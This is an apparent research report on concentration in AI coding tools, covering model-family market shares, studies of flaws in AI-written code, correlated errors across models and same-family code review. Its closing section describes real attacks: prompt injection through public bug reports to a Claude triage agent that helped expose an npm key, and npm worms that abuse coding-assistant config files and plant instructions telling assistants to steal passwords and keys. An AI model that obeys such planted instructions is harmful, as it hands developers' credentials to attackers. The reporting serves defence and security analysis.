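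Claude's true share of the credits is probably well inside its range, because Copilot and Cursor both run a mixture of models. Jellyfish tracks which models engineers use at more than 1,300 companies. Between June and July 2026, the share of Copilot users who used Claude Sonnet 5 rose by 11.4 percentage points, more than for any other model. Among Cursor users it rose by 5.5 points, behind Grok 4.5 at 11.2. These figures only measure changes in use, so they don't show how much of the work Claude did in either tool. If Claude did half the work in each, its share of the credits would be about 80%.

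One large user can shift these numbers a lot. More than half of Copilot's credits came from repositories belonging to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so has its own reasons to use Copilot. Excluding those repositories would raise Claude's minimum.

A family's share of AI-written code also differs from its share of all code. Marked commits made up about 3% of all commits in these repositories over the year, and Claude provably contributed to about 2% of all commits, far below the 94% share that Windows had in 2002. Even if one family had started every pull request that GitHub attributed to agents in September, its share would have been below the 50% ceiling that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. This comparison is reassuring only as long as human programmers write much of the remaining code and AI's share stops growing.

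### Why some tools look bigger than they are

A tool's share of signatures depends on how often it signs as well as how much it writes. Suppose two tools each write half of all AI code. If one signs 80% of its commits and the other signs 4%, the first will have 95% of the signatures.

Claude Code signs its commits by default. Codex does not sign commits, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), and when developers run it from the command line on their own machines, its commits look like their own work. The few Codex credits in critical packages presumably come from developers who added them by hand or through some other tool. Google's Gemini command-line tool doesn't sign by default either.

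Cursor's history shows how much attribution can affect commit counts. Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026. After it changed how it attributes work, Amplifying could count roughly a million of its commits a month through the spring. But JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that the share using Cursor at work fell from 18% in January to 12% in May–July.

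Surveys are a useful check on the counts because they don't depend on signatures. JetBrains found that 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, 21% used Copilot and 16% used Codex. Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026) gives figures from the vendor Exceeds for each developer's main tool: 28% for Claude Code, 24% for Cursor, 17% for Copilot and 11% for Codex. Claude Code comes first in both, but its lead over Codex is much smaller than in the signature counts.

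| Measure | Claude Code | Codex | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits in critical packages, year to July 2026 | 9,974 | 236 | 42 to 1 |
| Marked public pull requests in one week of November 2026 (Amplifying) | 1.9 million | 286,000 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Developers whose main tool it is, 2026 (Exceeds) | 28% | 11% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Developers who use it at work, May–July 2026 (JetBrains) | 39% | 16% | 2.4 to 1 |

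Some of the difference reflects actual use. Codex was growing fast, and in January the ratio in JetBrains' survey was 6 to 1, so an average over the year would favour Claude Code more than the summer figures do. Maintainers of critical packages may also prefer Claude Code. Still, if users of each tool wrote the same amount of code on average, Claude Code would have to leave a credit 7 to 17 times as often as Codex to explain the gap between the surveys' ratios and 42 to 1.

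### How far to trust the public index

Amplifying's December edition attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests to 22 agents, and 83% of them to Claude Code. It counts Codex in pull requests and Claude Code mostly in commits, and one pull request can contain dozens of commits. Amplifying warns against reading these figures as a like-for-like ranking.

The edition's figures update automatically, but its text has not kept up. The text calls Google's agent Jules a "quiet riser" at 9 pull requests a week, and says the output of Copilot's agent has halved since December 2025, although the figures show a fall from 45,000 pull requests a week to 170. Both agents lost at least 99% of their visible output within four weeks, which looks more like a broken detector than a sudden loss of users. Claude Code's all-time total of 4.2 million pull requests is also hard to believe when the edition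 counts 1.9 million in a single week.

Amplifying's most useful figure is probably that 17.5% of all public pull requests created on one day at the end of November carried Claude Code's mark. In a separate sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, the share was 16.9%. At least one public pull request in six therefore came from what is almost certainly one model family, and the real share is higher because some projects' merging methods strip the marks. All other agents together accounted for less than 1% of the same sample, which is too low to be consistent with the weekly counts, in which Codex alone had 15% as many pull requests as Claude Code. Claude Code has between 82% and 95% of marked pull requests, depending on which of Amplifying's measures one uses, but one can infer little from either figure about agents that leave no mark.

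### What developers report using

The surveys have weaknesses. JetBrains sells coding tools and recruits some respondents from its own users, though it reweights the results to correct for that. Exceeds also sells to this market. Stack Overflow (2026) surveyed 1,100 people in late April and got a different ranking: 65% chose Copilot for work with a single agent and 50% chose Claude Code. Employers may explain part of the disagreement. According to Exceeds, 40% of large companies use Copilot, but it is the main tool of only 17% of developers. A developer may well have Copilot because the company pays for it but do most of the work in another tool.

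The main-tool figures give another estimate of Claude's share that doesn't rely on signatures. Between 28% and 69% of developers mainly use Claude, depending on whether Copilot and Cursor run no Claude models or only Claude models. The equivalent range for GPT is 11% to 52%. Neither range includes the roughly one-fifth of developers who mainly use another tool or none. Claude is probably the largest model family in coding, but the data don't establish that it writes most AI code, and GPT could be close behind.

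Spending would be another good check, since customers pay whether or not a tool signs its work. Amplifying's figures imply yearly revenue of about $4 billion for Cursor and about $2.4 billion for Claude Code, which would put Cursor first. That ranking is doubtful, partly because the Claude Code figure may be old. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave no updated revenue for Claude Code when it filed for its stock market listing in October. Some of what Cursor's customers pay also presumably goes to the developers of the models they use.

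### Many models, few families

GitHub published apparent evidence against concentration. Users on its paid Copilot plans used 47 models in September 2026, up from 29 in May, and each model accounted for less than 25% of requests, @IT reports. The analysis covers requests between mid-July and mid-October in which the developer explicitly chose a model.

This limits how much any one model can dominate among Copilot users, but a family with five models could still take every request without any of them reaching 25%. GitHub sorted the models into three groups: general-purpose models took 38% of requests, models for deep reasoning 37%, and fast, cheap models 25%. Its examples for each group included at least one Claude model and one GPT model. If a different Claude model took half of the requests in each group, Claude models would have 50% of all requests, but the most popular one would have only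 19%.

Whether to count models or families depends on how similar the models in a family are. GitHub's finding is reassuring if each new model has its own weaknesses, but 47 models could amount to four or five sources if models inherit weaknesses from shared training data and methods.

GitHub also left out requests in which the user let Copilot choose the model. Copilot's "auto" mode estimates how complex a task is and picks a model that can do it cheaply. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, told Observer that Copilot's customers have the advantage of "not just being locked into a single model family". That is true of customers who choose their own model, but for the others GitHub's selection rule determines which family writes the code. Changing that rule could move a lot of work from one family to another overnight.

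Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, could increase the number of model families that write code. But under 2% of the companies in Jellyfish's data used them regularly in August, although use had doubled in six weeks. Two Chinese families, Kimi and GLM, were each used by about half of the engineers who used any open-weight model.

### Which tools review code

GitHub says that use of AI-assisted code review rose by more than 90% in a year. *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) found that by March 2026 AI tools wrote over 60% of the reviews that bot accounts posted on public projects, up from about 20% at the start of 2025. These percentages exclude reviews by people.

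| AI tool | Reviews, 9 February to 10 March 2026 | Share of these eight | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 179,965 | 41% | Not stated |
| GitHub Copilot | 91,596 | 21% | Not stated |
| Codex | 47,694 | 11% | GPT |
| Gemini Code Assist | 43,520 | 10% | Gemini |
| Cursor | 27,250 | 6% | Not stated |
| Devin | 19,953 | 5% | Not stated |
| Greptile | 17,693 | 4% | Not stated |
| Claude | 12,002 | 3% | Claude |

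The leading reviewer, CodeRabbit, barely appears in the rankings of tools that write code, so the tools used for writing and reviewing look fairly separate. It is impossible to tell whether the model families are separate too, because CodeRabbit may well run models from the same families that write the code. If Codex always uses GPT and Gemini Code Assist always uses Gemini, Claude's share of these reviews could be anywhere from 3% to 79%.

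AI review matters most when no person also reviews the code. At the median company in Jellyfish's data, only 0.7% of merged pull requests had comments or reviews from AI tools and none from a human. Among the companies that rely most on AI-only review, the share was 3.5% or more. Amplifying found much less human review in public projects. In its sample of 268 merged pull requests by agents in July and August, 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. All came from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark).

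These two results are compatible. Jellyfish counted human-written pull requests as well as agents' work, and its 0.7% includes only changes that an AI tool reviewed, so it leaves out pull requests that got no review at all. Companies that pay to track their engineers probably also enforce review more strictly than small public projects do. Amplifying found large differences between agents, with people reviewing nearly everything from Cursor and Copilot's agent but less than half of what Codex and Devin wrote. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample had only 268 pull requests, divided among several agents.

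### When a family reviews its own code

None of these counts record the model on both sides of a review, so they can't show how often a family checks its own code. If tools assigned reviewers without regard to who wrote the code, the answer would follow from the families' shares:

share reviewed by the same family = sum over families of (share of code written × share of code reviewed)

As an invented example, suppose three model families write 60%, 30% and 10% of the code and review 30%, 50% and 20% of it. The family that wrote the code would then also review it 35% of the time (18% + 15% + 2%).

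A company with a contract for one family's models will probably use them for both writing and review, which makes the share of code written and reviewed by the same family higher than it would be if models were assigned at random. According to a summary by Plushcap (2026), GitHub's coding agent checks its own changes with Copilot's review feature, but users can choose the model that writes the code. So the models that write and review the code may come from the same family or from different ones, and the user may not know which.

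Amplifying found a small set of cases where one company's tool corrected another's work. Between May and October, CodeRabbit opened 519 pull requests on public projects to fix problems it had found in review. At least 81 of them followed work that credited another AI tool or model, and developers merged 57 of the 81. Of the 74 original pull requests behind those fixes, 51 credited Claude. A separate reviewing tool does find things to change in Claude's code, but these counts don't show how often, or whether the model inside CodeRabbit came from a different family.

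Some review tools also write code. CodeRabbit opened 6,544 pull requests in that period, 1,672 of them after a developer asked it in a chat to make the change. If CodeRabbit then reviews one of these pull requests, the same tool has both written and reviewed the code.

### What happened when OpenAI tried to leave Cursor

If users can easily replace one model family with another, losing access to one is only an inconvenience, and sceptics are right that no developer has a lasting hold on its customers. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor was a partial test of how easily users can switch.

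On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given its experience with Musk's companies. Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI's contract allowed it to withdraw if Cursor changed owners.

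Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists three options for Cursor users who relied on GPT: switch to Claude or another model within Cursor, install OpenAI's Codex extension and use Cursor only as an editor, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account. The third option would restore GPT for chat and for agents that run in the editor, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents, the command line or scheduled tasks. Any of these would suit a programmer who asks for one feature at a time, but a company that had built automated processes on Cursor's cloud agents and GPT would have more work to do.

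The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement also covers the GPT-6 models. OpenAI had refused to supply new models under the old contract, so Cursor's users had apparently gone about three months without GPT-6 unless they paid OpenAI separately.

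Even a real cutoff would have been an easy test, because OpenAI's share of Cursor was small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put it at about 5%, which Tom's Guide describes as a share of the tool's model traffic and Engadget as a share of its customers. If a family with a share s disappears, the remaining families have to increase their work by s / (1 − s). That is about 5% for a share of 5%, but 150% for a share of 60%, so the other developers would need the computing power to run two and a half times as much work as before. One insurer can leave Claude in an afternoon, but the Cursor case doesn't show whether everyone could leave it in the same week.

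Developers can change tools quickly. In JetBrains' surveys, the share of developers using Codex rose from 3% in January to 16% by the summer, and the share using Claude Code rose from 18% to 39%. New models spread even faster. Among Claude Code users, the share who used Claude Sonnet 5 rose by 16.2 percentage points in one month.

This speed helps users cope with outages and avoid lock-in, but it makes shared flaws harder to contain. If a new model has a flaw that its developer missed, a large share of users will have adopted the model before anyone has had much time to study the code it writes. A tool's owner can also influence which models users switch to. Grok 4.5 gained more users within Cursor than any other model in the month after SpaceX agreed to buy the tool. It may simply have been a good model, but it was not among the five biggest gainers in Copilot.

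### Which languages and components agents choose

Even if model families make different mistakes, they could make software more uniform by choosing the same languages and components. GitHub's data provide some evidence of this. Among repositories created in 2026, TypeScript was the main language in 35% of those with signs of agent use and 24% of those without. When a user doesn't specify a language, agents choose from a narrower range than people do, and choose TypeScript most often.

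The difference between 35% and 24% doesn't measure the agents' influence. TypeScript makes programmers declare what kind of data each part of a program handles, so software can catch some errors before the program runs. Developers who use agents may choose it for that reason, or because they are building websites, for which TypeScript is a natural choice. Among repositories created before 2026, the figures were 27% and 17%, so the gap was already 10 points and has grown by only one, while TypeScript became more common in both groups. Rust, a language known for preventing memory errors, grew fastest in percentage terms, so agents have not stopped smaller languages from spreading.

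An agent's choice of package is more worrying than its choice of language, because programs that use the same package share all of its flaws, while programs in the same language need not share any code. Amplifying reports that React and Next.js, two popular frameworks for building websites, together accounted for more of the agent work it sampled than the next ten frameworks combined. But both were popular before agents existed, and Amplifying doesn't compare the figure with what people choose on their own. Agents signed only 16.3% of public pull requests for Vue, a rival to React, compared with 30.1% across all the languages Amplifying tracks. Agents may be steering new projects away from Vue, or Vue's users may prefer tools that don't sign their work.

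Agents can concentrate the choice of components without taking over completely. Suppose ten packages can handle the insurers' document uploads, and human programmers choose the most popular one 30% of the time. If agents choose it 80% of the time and make the choice in 40% of new projects, its overall share rises to 50% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80%). Burtch's Kaggle contestants let the model settle whatever they didn't care about, which suggests that people would seldom overrule such a choice.

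A flaw in the most popular package would then expose half of all insurers at once, though it would be easier to trace and repair than a thousand separate copies of the same mistake. That package may also be the safest of the ten, because more people have examined it. But its maintainers become a much more valuable target for an attacker like Jia Tan.

Using several model families might not help. GitHub observed the preference for TypeScript among agents in general, and families trained on much of the same public code have probably seen the same packages recommended most often. An insurer that switches from Claude to GPT to avoid its competitors' mistakes may still end up with the same upload package.

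## Whether AI-written code has more flaws, and whether models make the same ones

Reliance on a few model families is a bigger problem if AI-written code has more flaws than the human code it replaces, or if different models tend to make the same mistakes, and either can be true without the other.

### Early tests of Copilot

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot tasks built around the most dangerous common types of security flaw. According to Ghanem, about 40% of the programs it wrote contained exploitable vulnerabilities. The researchers picked tasks that are easy to get wrong, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary code. No human programmers did the same tasks, so we can't conclude from the study that Copilot was worse than people.

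Perry and colleagues (2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The overconfidence may matter more than the flaws, because developers who trust code have less reason to check it. But the evidence was mixed even at the time. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant did better on security.

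### Code that developers kept

Developers throw away some of what a model writes and edit the rest, so the code that ends up in projects may be better than raw output. Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments that credited an AI tool, and ran the scanner CodeQL on 7,703 of them. It found no recognised type of weakness in 87.9%. The share of flawed files was 16–19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 2.5–7% in TypeScript. More than nine in ten files credited ChatGPT, so the study mostly describes code that people copied from a chat window. The study did not compare these files with human-written ones.

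Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, covered newer tools and far more code. They examined about 302,600 commits marked as coming from Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, in 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars each. They ran scanners on each file before and after the commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

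Most of the 484,366 problems they found were untidy code. Possible security flaws made up 4.7% and came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the commits studied. In the most common kind, which could affect the insurer's upload form, the program builds a file's location from text that may come from outside, which can let a stranger reach files in other folders. Many such warnings are harmless in context. The researchers checked a sample of all types of problem by hand and found that about 86% were real.

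AI commits added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Human commits may well do the same, since most new features add code, but this study has no human comparison either. Its figures on survival are more informative. Of the problems Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for problems more than nine months old. Developers therefore seem to fix most problems early, and the ones they miss tend to stay.

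Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, provide the human baseline these studies lack. They collected functions and files that comments attributed to AI, up to the end of 2025. For each one, they looked for up to two pieces of human-written code of similar length in the same language and project, preferably from a nearby folder. The human code had to predate the project's first sign of AI use, so it was unlikely to include unmarked AI work.

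CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Much of that difference came from unused or ineffective code, which has little to do with security and accounted for 44.6% of the AI alerts and 51.0% of the human ones. If those shares apply to all alerts, excluding unused or ineffective code narrows the AI code's advantage from 26% to about 16%. High-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI and 0.52 for humans. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

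This is the best comparison of the group, but it probably makes AI code look slightly better than it is, because a developer who writes "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may have read it more carefully than one who accepts everything an agent does. Commits with AI code were also slightly more likely to need a later fix, and they took longer to stabilize over the next 90 days. New Relic found nearly twice as many critical runtime issues in AI code, contrary to the scanner results. Both findings can be true, because a scanner that reads code doesn't detect everything that goes wrong when the code runs.

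### What newer models write on risky tasks

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) again used tasks chosen for their risk. He gave four Claude models 26 requests for Python programs, covering nine types of weakness, and had each model answer each request 20 times. Two scanners then checked the code.

| Model | Average warnings per program | Programs with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 54.4% |
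| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 34.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 30.6% |

The largest model did best, but Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, so a newer version isn't always safer. Even Opus 4.8 triggered a warning in nearly half of its programs. This doesn't mean models haven't improved since Pearce's 40%, because a scanner warning is weaker evidence than an exploitable flaw and the tasks differ.

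| Study | What it tested | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues (2021) | Copilot on risky tasks | About 40% of programs vulnerable | No |
| Perry and colleagues (2022) | People with and without an assistant | Less secure code with the assistant | Yes |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files that credit an AI tool | 12.1% had a recognised weakness | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,600 AI-marked commits | 1.7% added a possible security flaw | No |
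| Mao and colleagues | AI code matched with older human code | Fewer alerts, equal high-risk alerts | Yes |
| Surikov | Four Claude models on risky tasks | 46–69% of programs had a warning | No |

The evidence supports fairly well the sceptics' claim that AI code is not clearly worse than human code, at least for code that developers keep. The high flaw rates come from tasks that researchers chose because they invite mistakes, and people might do badly on those too. But even at an equal rate per line, there will be more flaws if AI leads people to produce more code. None of the scanners is good at finding missing permission checks, so their counts can miss these flaws.

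### Separate authors, same mistakes

Long before AI, people worried that different programmers would make the same mistakes. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and using the majority answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and didn't communicate. The programs then ran on a million random inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that a later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few mistakes, mainly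 in geometry.

That paper repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI in place of the students. It covered 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same entry test the students' programs faced. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when only about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

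Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle will contain them if they form a long, thin triangle.

Using a different coding tool did little to change how the faulty programs failed. Among pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool. But none of the eleven Codex programs that passed the entry test had any failures. Several model families can therefore share mistakes that another family doesn't make, which is an argument for having more than one family available.

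The researchers also combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any two sound programs will outvote it. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

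Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error at only slightly different rates. He attributes the similarity to the public code they all trained on. C itself is probably part of the explanation too, since it leaves the programmer to manage memory, and people make the same errors in it. Even if two models both make memory errors often, they don't necessarily make them in the same place.

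### How to correct for accuracy

Two bad programs will share many failures simply because each has so many. A measure of sameness has to subtract the overlap that the failure rates alone would produce. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, do this for each pair of programs that solve the same problem:

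expected shared failures = (failures of the first × failures of the second) ÷ number of tests

z = (observed shared failures − expected shared failures) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5. By chance, they would share one failure on average. If they share four, z is about 3.6, and the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. But if the programs fail 20 and 18 tests, the expected overlap is 12, so if they share 12 failures, z is zero.

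Nogueira and colleagues applied this to twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that couldn't pass a few basic tests. The average z on ordinary inputs was 2.04, and in about 66% of pairs, the failures overlapped significantly more than chance. With ten tests per problem, two programs that fail exactly the same tests would score 3, so 2.04 is a strong correlation.

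The average on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, was 3.39. Most of that increase comes from having more tests, which raises the maximum score to about 4.4. As a share of the maximum, the overlap rose from roughly 68% to 77%.

On ordinary inputs, programs by the same model scored only 0.36 higher than programs by different models, so most of the correlation exists between models from different sources. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

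Some of this correlation would appear even without shared habits, because the formula assumes that every test is equally hard. A test that is hard for everyone makes any two programs look alike. Separating out the edge cases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Reading the code helps more. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that even failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

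Some mistakes were concentrated in a few models. Of 254 programs that were too slow in the same way, 209 came from four of the twelve models, and the strongest models never made that mistake.

The researchers also simulated majority votes among three programs. When one model wrote all three, the vote achieved about 27% of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently. With a mix of models, it achieved about 44%. Variety helps, but even the most reliable pairing of models did no better than the best model on its own. For a firm choosing how to have one component written, picking a good model matters more than mixing several.

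### Whether better models are more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models become more alike as they improve, which means progress will make the monoculture worse. It compared hundreds of models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one collection of 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Agreement was higher for accurate models and for models with shared characteristics.

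The same data suggest that GitHub's 47 models may not amount to 47 independent sources, because even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so over 99% of the time.

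Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also corrects for chance agreement. According to Ghanem, they found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable, and argued that this undermines using models to oversee other models.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The difference may come from the tasks. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so strong models that get it wrong are likely to pick the same one. A program can fail in many more ways, and the strong models in the coding study avoided the simple errors that the weak ones shared. The study's twelve models didn't include the largest ones, so it doesn't show how the best models of 2026 compare with each other. There is good evidence from exam questions that progress makes models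 more alike, but this hasn't been shown for code.

### Models that review their own code

Researchers have tested models as reviewers of their own work in several ways, with mixed results.

Models can often detect flaws that they failed to avoid when writing the code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 programs with mathematically proven vulnerabilities to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21%. Sun and colleagues' agents missed about 30% in a similar test.

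Such a figure doesn't show independence either. A reviewer that flagged all code as vulnerable would miss no flaws, so *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports false alarms alongside detections.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 contest problems and then review both models' drafts. The reviewer could read and rewrite a draft but couldn't run it. Claude's drafts failed on 10 problems and GPT's on 33.

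| Draft by | Reviewer | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | GPT | 3 | 13 | −10 |
| GPT | GPT | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| GPT | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |

Ghanem's ratio is meaningful only if the reviewer's own flaws and the others are equally hard to find. Claude left 70% of its own failures unrepaired but only 21% of GPT's, a ratio of about 3.3. This may not show a blind spot, because GPT also left 70% of Claude's failures unrepaired, and only 36% of its own, a ratio of about 0.5. Claude probably failed only on very hard problems, which both models struggled to repair.

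Comparing two reviewers on the same drafts is safer. Claude repaired five more of GPT's failures than GPT did. That could be because GPT misses the same mistakes when reviewing that it makes when writing, or because Claude is the better programmer. The two reviewers repaired the same number of Claude's failures, but there were only ten, too few to support a conclusion. The experiment does show that a reviewer from another model family can do harm, since GPT broke 13 of Claude's working programs. A firm that switches reviewers to gain independence could end up with worse code.

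The experiment doesn't establish whether a reviewer misses more security flaws in code from its own model family. It measured whether programs work, and an insecure program can still work. It also compared a model with itself, while firms often use two different models from one family. A fair test would also have to give both arrangements the same number of reviews, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* does, because a second review can help whichever model does it.

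*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested another reason a model might approve its own code, a preference for its own style, and found little sign of it. When Claude Haiku chose between its own solution and DeepSeek's without knowing who wrote which, it chose its own 75% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solution about 64% of the time. Much of the remaining difference came from a preference for documented code, and no model significantly preferred its own work once the researchers made the style uniform.

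Studies of models that rate ordinary text are just as divided. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites one in which eight of 20 models favoured their own writing and nine marked it down. Another study found that models gave a small advantage, of 3.4 to 8.4 points, to other models in their own family.

Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found that models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified, because strong models tend to be right, but that it does harm on questions the model itself got wrong. Those are the cases where a firm needs a reviewer, so an average over all code could make a same-family reviewer look better than it is.

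### How much of the monoculture argument holds

The data support the monoculture argument's central claim that models make the same mistakes far more often than independent authors would. They give much less support to the idea that the danger comes from one model family dominating the market. Most of the correlation that Nogueira and colleagues measured was between different models, so it was too optimistic to treat the four families in the earlier example on shared flaws as independent. Several families are still better than one, as Codex's clean record in the missile experiment suggests, but splitting the market evenly among them would leave many shared flaws.

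It is still unknown whether models share more flaws with each other than human programmers do. Programs written by Knight and Leveson's students also failed on some of the same inputs, and Mao and colleagues found that the same two types of alert were the most common in human and AI code. Humans can also spread flaws by duplicating code. In the same study, about 27% of the lines in human code were duplicates from other files, against 13% in AI code. A fair comparison would require giving the same problems to large groups of programmers and models, and measuring the overlap in each group's flaws in the same way.

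The claim about reviewers with shared blind spots is plausible but unproven.

Most of these experiments used contest problems, which spell out what the program must do. Nogueira and colleagues argue that these are the conditions most favorable to independent errors, since real requests are vaguer and leave more room for a shared misreading. Ambiguities in the missile specification caused some of the joint failures in that experiment. If the insurers' developers don't mention who may open a document, a second model family has no more information about the rule than the first, and neither does a reviewer who sees only the request and the code. Stating the rule in the request may do more to prevent that flaw than changing models.

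## How attackers have reached software through coding tools

The shared mistakes in those experiments were accidental, but an outside attacker can also use a popular tool or model to reach many firms at once. The attacker can tamper with the tool, register package names that models invent, or plant material in the data that models learn from. Most of the recorded harm came from tampered tools and packages.

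### Compromised tools and extensions

In July 2025, an intruder added code to the extension that connects Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division AWS, to the popular editor VS Code. AWS shipped the code to users in version 1.84.0. The intruder meant it to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The AWS notice doesn't give the number of people who installed the version or how long it was available.

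On 23 July, AWS said that an attempted change had not affected any end-users. In its 25 July update, it acknowledged that customers had received the malicious code and told them to remove it. Companies' own notices are the best sources for most of these cases, but their first versions can be wrong.

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the version was available for about eight hours, and the only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users had not asked for. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads.

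The harm was small, but an AI agent had helped to expose the npm key. Cline had let Claude sort incoming bug reports on a system where the model could run commands. Anyone on GitHub could submit a report and try to slip instructions to the model through prompt injection. A researcher warned Cline on 1 January, but the company acted only after he published the problem on 9 February. It then deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one working. Cline correctly replaced the keys for its VS Code extension, so the intruder could not use them to reach its users.

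Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, did more damage in May. In six minutes on 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). At least one of those packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that the same campaign published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in an hour on 19 May. The worm stole developers' passwords and keys, which the attackers used to infect more packages.

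The attackers did not need AI coding assistants to get in, but in the 19 May attack they used the settings of VS Code and Claude Code to keep the malware on infected machines. Editors and assistants load these settings from configuration files in a project's folder. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a June variant, Miasma, that also used the settings of Gemini and Cursor, so opening an infected project could be enough to run it. Miasma turned up again in July, in AsyncAPI packages with up to millions of weekly downloads, according to @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026). These packages carried valid certificates of origin because the attackers had published them through AsyncAPI's own build system.

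A smaller worm in February, which appeared in at least 19 packages, had gone further by planting instructions for the assistants to steal passwords and keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

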